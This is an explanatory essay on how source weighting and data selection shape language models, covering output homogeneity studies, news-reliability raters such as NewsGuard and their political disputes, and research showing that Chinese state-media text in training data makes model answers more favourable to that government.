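In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They measured how similar the answers were on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

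In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models' answers do repeat each other, but less than the original comparison suggested.

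Language models compared time to a river in 80.5% of the answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, and in 90.2% of the answers the team analyzed from the original study. People have made that comparison since antiquity, though, and neither study measured how often people make it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but gave up on using them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

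### Does source weighting cause the narrowing?

These studies compare finished models, which differ in training text, size and what their developers did after pretraining, so none of them isolates the effect of source weighting. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why models are similar, and suggest shared data or training on text from other models as possible causes.

Post-training plays a large part in narrowing a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed several versions of Olmo 3 that started from the same pretrained model, and measured how much the meaning of their answers varied, averaged over 15 tasks. One version learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, and lost 62% of its variety at that stage. Another had lost 38% after learning from a broader mix of examples, and lost a further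 23% of the original amount in preference training, which teaches a model to produce the answers that judges prefer. The two versions ended with 38% and 34% of the original variety. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards kept 93%.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, so losing it was good. Less variety among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one coding test, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

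Because every version had the same pretraining corpus, the experiment can't show whether different source weights would have made the starting model broader or narrower. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, give a reason to think that pretraining matters too. They taught a pretrained model to write metaphors, using examples that left out the test topics. It still kept repeating certain comparisons for most of those topics. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not use it and wrote about rivers in 48% of its metaphors. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this.

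Source weights could affect which comparisons a model favours if those preferences come from pretraining. But Fortier and colleagues' preliminary analysis found that a comparison's frequency in the corpus did not by itself predict whether the model would favour it. Narrowing is also not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the data they should match, and that further training can correct this.

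Two studies suggest that selecting text for quality can narrow what a corpus covers. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), models trained on quality-filtered web pages predicted computer code worse than models trained on pages chosen for their variety, apparently because the filtered pages contained less code. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) suggests that just changing the examples of good text used to train a classifier can change which subjects it selects. Neither study tested the range of views on a single subject, and both selected text based on the text itself rather than its source.

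A direct test would train two models on the same crawl, one with source weights and one without, and give both the same post-training. Researchers could then apply Wright and colleagues' diversity measure to both models, counting correct claims separately from false ones. If source weighting removed only false claims, the overall diversity score would fall but the diversity of correct claims would stay the same.

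### When less communication helps

Some philosophers think a community can reach the truth more often if its members hear less from one another. Zollman (2007) tested this with computer simulations in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. The simulated agents are like doctors choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better so far and shares the results with certain colleagues. If an early trial of the new treatment goes badly by chance and every doctor hears about it, they may all give it up, and nobody then collects the evidence that would show they were wrong. If only a few doctors hear about the trial, others keep using the new treatment and may discover that it works. In some of Zollman's simulations, less connected communities were more reliable but took longer to agree.

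Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that extreme initial beliefs could also keep scientists exploring. But when he combined extreme beliefs with limited information, the disagreement never ended. Zollman used ulcers as his example. In the usual account, a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers because his result was so widely known. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) challenges this account. Its analysis of earlier medical papers suggests that researchers had abandoned the theory before Palmer's study appeared, so the case does not show that too much communication led them to drop it.

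Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of these simulations and found that the benefit of less communication often disappeared. They found it mainly when the problem was hard, for example because the two treatments were almost equally good and each trial was small. They call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that diversity does harm when it delays agreement on a successful theory.

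Hiding good evidence from a language model to make it more independent would therefore be a mistake. Zollman's mechanism still gives developers a reason to keep minority theories in the corpus. If millions of people consult one model, a single set of source weights can affect all of them, much as one misleading trial affects a fully connected group of doctors. A model can give an unpopular theory a low probability and still describe it well enough for a researcher to test it.

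### Knowledge that no institution has recorded

Suppose the official chart of a small harbour shows a channel six metres deep, based on a twenty-year-old survey. Local fishers know the channel has silted up and is now two metres deep. Dozens of mapping and travel websites copy the chart, while one fisher mentions the real depth in a forum post full of spelling mistakes. A system that scores sources by agreement would give the fisher a low score, a quality filter might remove the post, and many models would give the official figure anyway.

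In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white jury refuses to believe. Fricker does not count innocent mistakes as injustices. A developer who gives an unknown forum a low weight because it has no track record isn't necessarily prejudiced. A filter that lowers the fisher's score for spelling or dialect is harder to excuse, because neither has anything to do with knowing the depth of a harbour.

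Fricker also points out that prejudice can work in advance, when nobody asks certain people what they know. This point applies even better to training corpora. If the fishers discuss the channel only in conversation on the quay, source weights cannot help, because there is no text to weight.

Wright and colleagues found some evidence of a similar gap between languages. They compared models' claims about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia pages in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English pages significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was never true. Some difference is unsurprising because they asked their questions in English. Wikipedia is also a written and edited source, so the comparison can't measure knowledge that people have never written down. Retrieval helped less for countries whose search results were less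 diverse, so it may not fill the gap when the documents are missing too.

Giving every local claim extra credit would be a poor solution, because some fishers are wrong about the channel and many traditional remedies do not work. Fricker's account supports giving people the credibility they deserve, which requires evidence about what they know. Developers could score sources separately by subject, so that a forum with no standing in medicine could still get a high weight on local tides. They could also give more weight to a claim that people checked themselves than to another copy of the chart. In this case, somebody could settle the question by measuring the channel's depth with a weighted rope, then publish the result where a crawler would find it.

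## Who rates news sources, and why are the ratings disputed?

No developer can check every claim from thousands of news outlets, but a developer can use a reliability list, which is a published or licensed set of judgements about which outlets to trust. Three well-known lists come from the company NewsGuard, the website Media Bias/Fact Check and the volunteer editors of Wikipedia. All three raters consider an outlet's record, but none of them checks a random sample of its claims to count how many are true.

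### NewsGuard's hundred points

Steven Brill, who started the cable channel Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, founded NewsGuard in 2018. Its journalists have rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They check each website against nine criteria, which NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* weights as follows:

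| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
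| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact details or biographies | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. If an analyst thinks a site may fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the site for comment before publishing. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the result. NewsGuard concedes that pass-fail marking makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit impractical when people have to rate thousands of sites.

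A developer could not use a NewsGuard score as *r* in Bayes' rule, because a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of a site's claims are true. Suppose the county naturalists' club from earlier ran a news site that was always right but never named its owner, editor or writers. It would lose 17.5 points for the missing names and probably another 12.5 for corrections, because NewsGuard looks for at least one a year and the club would have nothing to correct. Its score would then be 70. A site that often misled its readers on important subjects would fail the first criterion and very likely the second, but could still score 60 by passing the other seven. NewsGuard describes both scores as "Credible with Exceptions".

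Most outlets are not like either of these. Editors who sign their articles and publish corrections have more to lose from a mistake, so the transparency criteria may well help predict accuracy. But the criteria measure accuracy only indirectly, and they favour organizations with enough staff to maintain a corrections page.

### Media Bias/Fact Check

Dave Van Zandt founded Media Bias/Fact Check in 2015, according to Wikipedia's *Media Bias/Fact Check*. The site has reviewed 10,808 sources, by the count in Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*. It rates political bias and factual reporting separately. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the formula for the factual score, which runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst):

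score = 0.40*F* + 0.25*S* + 0.25*T* + 0.10*B*

The site marks each source from 0 to 10 for failed fact checks (*F*), poor sourcing (*S*), lack of transparency (*T*) and one-sidedness (*B*). In its own example, marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 give a score of 5.45, which counts as "Mixed".

The mark for failed fact checks rises by one for each failure in the past five years that the outlet has not corrected, up to ten. An outlet with three such failures gets the same mark whether it publishes two articles a day or two hundred. Fact-checkers also presumably pay more attention to outlets with large audiences. By the formula, an outlet with ten failures and perfect marks for everything else would score 4.0, or "Mostly Factual", while an outlet with no failures that cited no sources and disclosed nothing about itself would score 5.0, or "Mixed".

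Reviewers must read at least ten headlines and five full stories. If one in ten of an outlet's stories contained a serious error, there would be a 59% chance that all five were free of serious errors. Reviewers may read much more, and they also rely on other organizations' fact checks.

The site also gives each outlet a "credibility" rating, which is easily confused with the factual one. An outlet can get up to four points for its factual rating, three for being politically centrist, two for high traffic and one for being at least ten years old. A new left-wing or right-wing site with few readers and a perfect factual rating gets 5 points, which is "medium" credibility. A popular, centrist, long-established outlet with a "Mixed" factual rating gets 7, which is "high". A developer who selected sources by this rating would be partly selecting for popularity and political moderation, so the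 factual rating would be the better choice.

### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

Wikipedia editors decide through public discussion whether articles may cite a particular newspaper. Wikipedia's *Perennial sources list*, begun in 2018, summarizes the outcomes for outlets that editors repeatedly argue about. According to the list, which has five categories, a source with a good rating is still subject to the ordinary rules of editing, and a bad rating is not an outright ban.

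Wikipedia editors made their best-known decision in 2017, before the perennial sources list existed. They decided that the British newspaper the *Daily Mail* had a reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. It became the first source they formally deprecated, which means that articles should generally not cite it. In 2018 they also deprecated Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site. Editors may still cite Occupy Democrats for its own opinions, but not for facts, according to the list's page *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/6*.

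This method has some advantages for source weighting because anyone can read the arguments behind a rating, and editors can reopen a discussion when an outlet changes. But the participants are self-selected, and the list covers only sources they have argued about. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* warns that it is not a general list of reliable and unreliable sources, and that "context matters tremendously". A developer who gave a low weight to every unlisted outlet would be treating obscure outlets as if they were inaccurate.

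### Which lists do AI developers use?

NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies, but these sales do not show that anyone has used the ratings to weight training text. WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) counts AI companies among NewsGuard's main customers and says they want to know where they are more likely to find information they can trust. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) also lists AI developers as buyers. Neither article names a company that trained a model with the ratings.

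The most specific example is Microsoft, which licensed NewsGuard's products to "train" a new version of the Bing search engine, according to Wikipedia's article on NewsGuard. This account is second-hand, and "train" could mislead, because a search engine can use ratings to choose which pages to retrieve or how to label them without changing what its language model learned in pretraining.

Researchers use Media Bias/Fact Check heavily. The site cites a 2026 count of 372 scholarly papers that mention it, including 263 on misinformation. Researchers also tested GPT-3's quality filter on two groups of news outlets chosen by the site's ratings, and the filter failed to tell them apart. They did not use the ratings to build a filter.

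Wikipedia's list is public, so a developer could use it without getting a licence or announcing it. The list probably also affects language models indirectly, because it influences which outlets Wikipedia's articles cite and therefore which claims the articles contain. Developers train on those articles, so an outlet that Wikipedia's editors distrust can lose influence on a model even if the developer has never seen the list.

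### Do the raters agree?

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into a single set covering 11,520 websites. Wikipedia's article on Media Bias/Fact Check refers to studies that found the site's ratings agreed closely with those of NewsGuard, BuzzFeed journalists and an independent set of fact checks.

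This agreement shows that the raters do not each invent their scores, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the raters are not independent. Media Bias/Fact Check rarely checks facts itself and relies mainly on members of an international network of fact-checkers. Other raters may read the same fact checks, and most share the same professional ideas about good journalism, so they could all be wrong about the same outlets.

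Ratings by ordinary people are a partial check on professional ratings. For *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked roughly 1,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but people in both parties trusted them more than hyperpartisan or fake news sites.

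Familiarity may explain some of this. People tended to distrust sites they had never heard of, which works well when most of the obscure sites in a test are fake. The panel's ratings became much less useful when the researchers dropped answers from people who did not know a site. Such a panel would probably give a low rating to an excellent local paper or specialist journal.

Yang and Menczer tested language models as raters in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*. The models' ratings had an average correlation of about 0.8 with one another but only about 0.5 with those of human experts. By default, the models tended to favour liberal outlets, and when told to take on a partisan identity, they shifted their ratings to match it. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a developer who used one model's ratings to weight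 the next model's training text would risk passing on the first model's source preferences.

### Are the raters biased, or are the outlets less accurate?

The best-known complaint about NewsGuard is that it marks down conservative outlets. The website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, scores 20. Critics point out that *China Daily*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese government, received 44.5. Newsmax spokesman Bill Daddi told WTOP News that Brill, a donor to Democrats, set up NewsGuard to deprive conservative media of advertising.

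NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that many left-leaning outlets score below comparable right-leaning ones. Truthdig's *Trump’s FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* cites supporting scores reported in a *Wall Street Journal* editorial. The conservative *National Review* scored higher than CNN, and Fox News scored higher than MS NOW, the liberal channel formerly called MSNBC.

If NewsGuard used its current published weights, we can work out from these scores which of the two heaviest criteria each outlet passed. The other seven criteria are each worth a multiple of 2.5 points and add up to 60, so a site could score 44.5 only by passing the 22-point criterion on false content and failing the 18-point one on responsible reporting.

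| Outlet | Score | Passed on false content? | Passed on responsible reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Review* | 92.5 | Yes | Yes |
| CNN | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Fox News | 69.5 | Yes | No |
| MS NOW | 49.5 | Yes | No |
| *China Daily* | 44.5 | Yes | No |
| Newsmax | 20 | No | No |
| Xinhua, China's state news agency | 7.5 | No | No |

The criterion on false content accounts for 22 of the 24.5 points between *China Daily* and Newsmax, so most of the gap comes from NewsGuard's analysts deciding that Newsmax publishes significant falsehoods and *China Daily* does not. One possible reason for that decision is that a paper can serve a government by leaving things out, and so publish fewer statements that an analyst can show to be false. NewsGuard does count some omissions as egregiously misleading, but omissions are harder to identify than false statements. Xinhua's score shows that NewsGuard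 does not treat Chinese state media leniently as a rule.

Neither side can settle whether the ratings are biased by comparing pairs of outlets, because there are thousands of outlets and each side can choose pairs that support its view. NewsGuard says that within a few months one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias towards them. These opposing accusations do not prove that its ratings are fair, because one of the groups could be right.

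Whether right-leaning outlets get lower ratings on average is a separate question from why they do. If a rater gave low scores to 30% of right-leaning outlets and 10% of left-leaning ones, the cause might be the rater's politics, but a fair rater would produce the same gap if the right-leaning outlets published more false claims. The criteria could also cause a gap. If raters give credit for having a corrections editor, small partisan sites rarely employ one, and more of those sites are on the right, then right-leaning outlets will score lower on average whether or not they make more mistakes.

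A study of NewsGuard's ratings found no bias against conservative outlets, according to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*. One of the researchers says that small and highly partisan sources tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard looks for, so its criteria give them "an objectively lower overall trustworthiness". The finding is a good answer to the charge that analysts mark conservative outlets more harshly than the criteria require, but it does not show that the criteria measure accuracy. A critic could therefore accept it and still object to the weights.

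A stronger test is to have the side that complains about the ratings do the rating. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) did roughly this in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users. Users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags before the 2020 election shared more links to low-quality news sites than those who had shared pro-Biden ones, even when the researchers defined low quality by the ratings of Republican laypeople alone. Liberal raters are therefore an unlikely explanation for the result. But the study measured which links people shared, so it does not establish whether any particular outlet's score is fair.

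The most direct test of whether the ratings are biased would be to have checkers from both parties verify random factual claims from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, with the outlets' names removed. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap in their ratings would be evidence of bias in the raters or their criteria, but if the right-leaning outlets made more errors, equal ratings would be biased.

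### The FTC's case against NewsGuard

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, became involved through advertising. Advertising agencies use NewsGuard's scores to avoid sites that could embarrass their clients, so a low score can cost an outlet money. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Trump appointed him chairman in January 2025.

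On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents. Its 31 requests covered the company's ratings, methods, finances and customers since 2018. The FTC said it was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable sites. Competition law generally lets a company refuse to advertise on a site, but it can forbid competing companies from agreeing to refuse together.

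In June the FTC attached a condition to a merger between Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG), then the third- and fourth-largest buyers of media advertising (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). As the FTC described the proposal, the merged company could not refuse to advertise with publishers because of their political views unless an individual client told it to. NewsGuard says the final version, dated September 26, also stops the company from using ratings that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". That wording closely describes NewsGuard's business, and NewsGuard says the FTC added it at Newsmax's urging.

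By January 2026, NewsGuard had handed over 41,183 pages and met with FTC staff at least ten times. The staff then narrowed their demand for documents considerably. The next day, NewsGuard asked the commission to cancel the demand. The company said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on February 6, arguing that they were violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions. The FTC's answer is in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, its refusal to cancel the demand. Ferguson wrote there that the investigation could not be retaliation for NewsGuard's ratings because many other organizations had received similar demands, including some that did not rate news. He added that any investigation costs its target money, and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed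 anything it published.

In April, the FTC and eight states settled with three more large advertising agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* reports that the agencies agreed that for ten years they would not join with others in withholding advertising over a publisher's political content. In its complaint, the FTC argued that a shared standard had removed a reason for the agencies to compete by developing better standards. The FTC then withdrew its demand to NewsGuard on April 17. According to The Washington Times (2026), it told the court that the settlement had made the investigation unnecessary.

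NewsGuard continued its lawsuit because the merger condition was still in force. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the condition during the case because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, a lawyer for the company told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The ruling left open whether the FTC had violated the First Amendment. NewsGuard appealed, and in August the FTC argued that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger condition had caused irreparable harm (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The appeal judges heard the case on October 6 and questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm the company had suffered (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). They had not ruled by the following day.

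The FTC has a reasonable point about collusion. If every large agency relies on one list, a mistaken score can cut an outlet off from most advertising, and no rival agency has a reason to notice the mistake. Language models would have a similar problem if every developer used the same ratings. But the merger condition, as NewsGuard describes it, also applies when one company independently decides to buy the ratings. That is much harder to justify as protecting competition, particularly when the condition singles out ratings of accuracy and journalistic standards.

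None of these orders applies to AI developers. Still, the FTC originally demanded that NewsGuard identify its customers and hand over its communications with them, and those customers include AI companies. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government could decide against using the ratings.

### Wikipedia and its rivals

Wikipedia's editors have faced similar accusations. In August 2025, two Republican members of the House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into organized attempts to bias Wikipedia articles. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, for records including identifying information about editors whom Wikipedia had disciplined. According to NewsGuard's complaint, Comer had earlier agreed on air with a Newsmax host that NewsGuard wanted to bully conservative media out of existence.

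Organized manipulation of Wikipedia is a real risk, and it matters to anyone who trains models on it. Identifying editors could also discourage honest ones. Most editors are unpaid and many use pseudonyms, so an editor who argued that a politician's favourite outlet was unreliable might have reason to worry about being named.

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001 and has long criticized it, published nine proposals for reform in September 2025. One was to abolish what he calls source blacklists, mainly the perennial-sources list. He also wanted Wikipedia to allow competing articles on the same subject, let the public rate articles, stop making decisions by "consensus" and end most indefinite blocks of editors. Wikipedia barred Sanger in June 2026.

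Jimmy Wales, the other co-founder, defends the preference for established sources by arguing that an encyclopedia should not treat a crank as the equal of a leading medical journal. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where most people on both sides would choose the same journals. It is a weaker answer to Sanger's complaint about political news, where editors have to judge outlets that large parts of the public trust.

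Without the list, editors would still have to decide whether an article could rely on the *Daily Mail*, but they would have the same argument on thousands of separate pages, and outsiders would be less likely to notice a pattern. Competing articles might represent disagreements better, but a developer who trained a model on them would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an alternative to Wikipedia written by its language model Grok. Many of its first articles closely followed Wikipedia's. Readers can suggest changes, but the model determines what the articles contain, without a community of editors. This removes the influence of Wikipedia's volunteers, but it gives one company control over both the model that writes the articles and the rules for choosing sources.

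Researchers at Cornell Tech compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that Grokipedia more often cited sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. This shows that Grokipedia's sourcing standards differ from Wikipedia's. But because the comparison relied on Wikipedia's own ratings, it could not show which encyclopedia was more accurate. To find that out, the researchers would need to check a sample of claims on which the two disagree.

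### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has also set political rules for the language models it buys. An executive order Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality: developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

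The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models should not favour. It covers only models bought by the federal government, but a company may not want to maintain a separate version for the government. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the rules, the company may have to pay for the model's removal.

In December 2025, the White House's budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to include the two principles in their contracts and obtain basic documents from the seller, such as its acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works and what its limits are. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order encourages agencies to accept such documents without demanding sensitive technical details such as a model's parameters.

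Neither the order nor the guidance lists acceptable news sources. A developer who gives more weight to accurate outlets could argue that the first principle requires this. But if the weights reduce the influence of conservative outlets more often than that of liberal ones, an official could treat the same decision as a partisan judgement under the second. The developer's best defence would be evidence that the weights make answers more accurate, preferably on questions that people from both parties helped to choose. Citing NewsGuard's scores alone would be a poor defence, given the FTC's view of the company.

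### Criticism and government pressure

Newsmax has every right to call NewsGuard biased, as NewsGuard accepts in its complaint. Competitors can publish different ratings, academics can test the existing ones, and customers can stop paying for them. NewsGuard also has critics on the left. Truthdig questions whether Crovitz is a good judge of accuracy, given that he once complained that influential climate scientists were one-sided. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023, and a court dismissed the case, ruling that the ratings were protected opinion.

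Unlike these critics, a regulator can demand a rating company's documents and approve a merger only if the merging companies promise not to buy its ratings. The US Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use such powers to coerce third parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Officials may still criticize a rater or enforce competition law against it, but it is hard to tell whether they would have taken the same action if they had liked the ratings.

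In a related case, a federal judge blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters for America, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, after finding evidence of "retaliatory animus", as Broadband Breakfast reports. An appeals court kept the block in place in October 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). The FTC argues that its demand to NewsGuard was part of a genuine investigation of the whole advertising industry.

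The difference also matters for accuracy. If a critic shows that NewsGuard overlooked false stories in *China Daily* or misjudged true ones on Newsmax, the company can correct the score and make its ratings more accurate. If the company raises Newsmax's score because it fears another investigation, the score will be a less reliable guide to Newsmax, and a developer who uses it won't be able to tell why it changed.

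## What happens where the state controls the press?

In some countries, officials decide what newspapers print, so they don't need to pressure the people who rate newspapers. An article in a national daily can name its author, quote a minister and contain no spelling mistakes, even though a government office supplied the text. A quality filter would probably score it highly, and most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested would have preferred it to a private person's account.

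State control of the press is the hardest case for trust in institutions. If a newspaper would praise the harvest in good and bad years alike, its praise is no evidence about the harvest, even if its football results are accurate. Fifty newspapers that print the same script provide no more evidence than one. State media can also mislead by leaving things out, which may be why *China Daily* passed NewsGuard's test for false content.

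### State-written text in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature*, followed this kind of text into language models. The studies began with two collections of Chinese news. One contained 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers, which earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches its users Xi Jinping's political thought.

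The researchers looked for the same runs of words in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its 189 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily with at least one of the articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall average.

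Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could give every Chinese state outlet a weight of zero and still leave most of this text in the corpus. To find the rest, the developer would have to search for the wording itself, as Waight and colleagues did. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, so removing whole pages would also remove other people's writing.

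Commercial developers rarely publish their corpora, so the researchers looked for traces of the state articles in the models' output. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished the state articles from other Chinese web text, and gave each model the first ten words. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They did so at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the ordinary Chinese web, so they had probably seen this wording in training. The test cannot show which sites the wording came from or how much of the training text it made up.

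### What extra training on state news does

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. Each copy read up to 64,000 documents of one kind:

- news articles that followed a government script
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years
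- ordinary Chinese web pages

All the copies then had the same training in following English instructions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model trained on none of the extra documents.

After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on unscripted state news or ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy, and the copy trained on unscripted state news described a hybrid system.

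Of the six studies, only this one shows that state media in training text can cause more favourable answers, because the researchers changed the documents and kept everything else the same. But the model was small and was trained on the articles near the end of its training, when new text tends to have the most influence. In a commercial model's training data, the articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Ordinary Chinese pages also had some effect, so part of the shift may come from Chinese web text in general, although censorship has presumably shaped that text too.

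### The same question in two languages

The extra training had its strongest effect on answers to questions asked in Chinese. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should also give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions they chose it 52.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In a larger test with language models as judges, the figures for China ranged from 68.8% with Claude Sonnet to 88.2% with Claude Opus. The researchers found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese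 question-and-answer sites.

These audits, run between November 2023 and September 2024, establish that asking in Chinese produces a more favourable answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese might be more favourable to China even without state direction, and a developer's post-training might work differently in the two languages. The audits measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate, so an English answer could be unfairly harsh.

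The researchers then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In early 2025, they asked four models about 134 political questions per country, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press was, according to the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were more critical in the local language. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it can't be explained just by some languages producing more positive answers about everything.

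The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, since countries with a controlled press may differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. They seem right that the effect exists. Nobody outside the companies knows how large it is in a commercial model, because measuring it would require training such a model with and without the state text.

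### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The researchers have since repeated the tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every commercial model they tested still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, according to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports that across 38 countries, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

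DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored only 0.59 on the China questions, where 0.5 means no difference between the languages. Its English answers were already so favourable to China that there was little room for a gap. Among the models the researchers compared, it was the most favourable to China in both languages. State text in the Chinese part of a corpus is a less natural explanation for a model's English answers, so the cause may be the developer's later training or the rules the developer works under.

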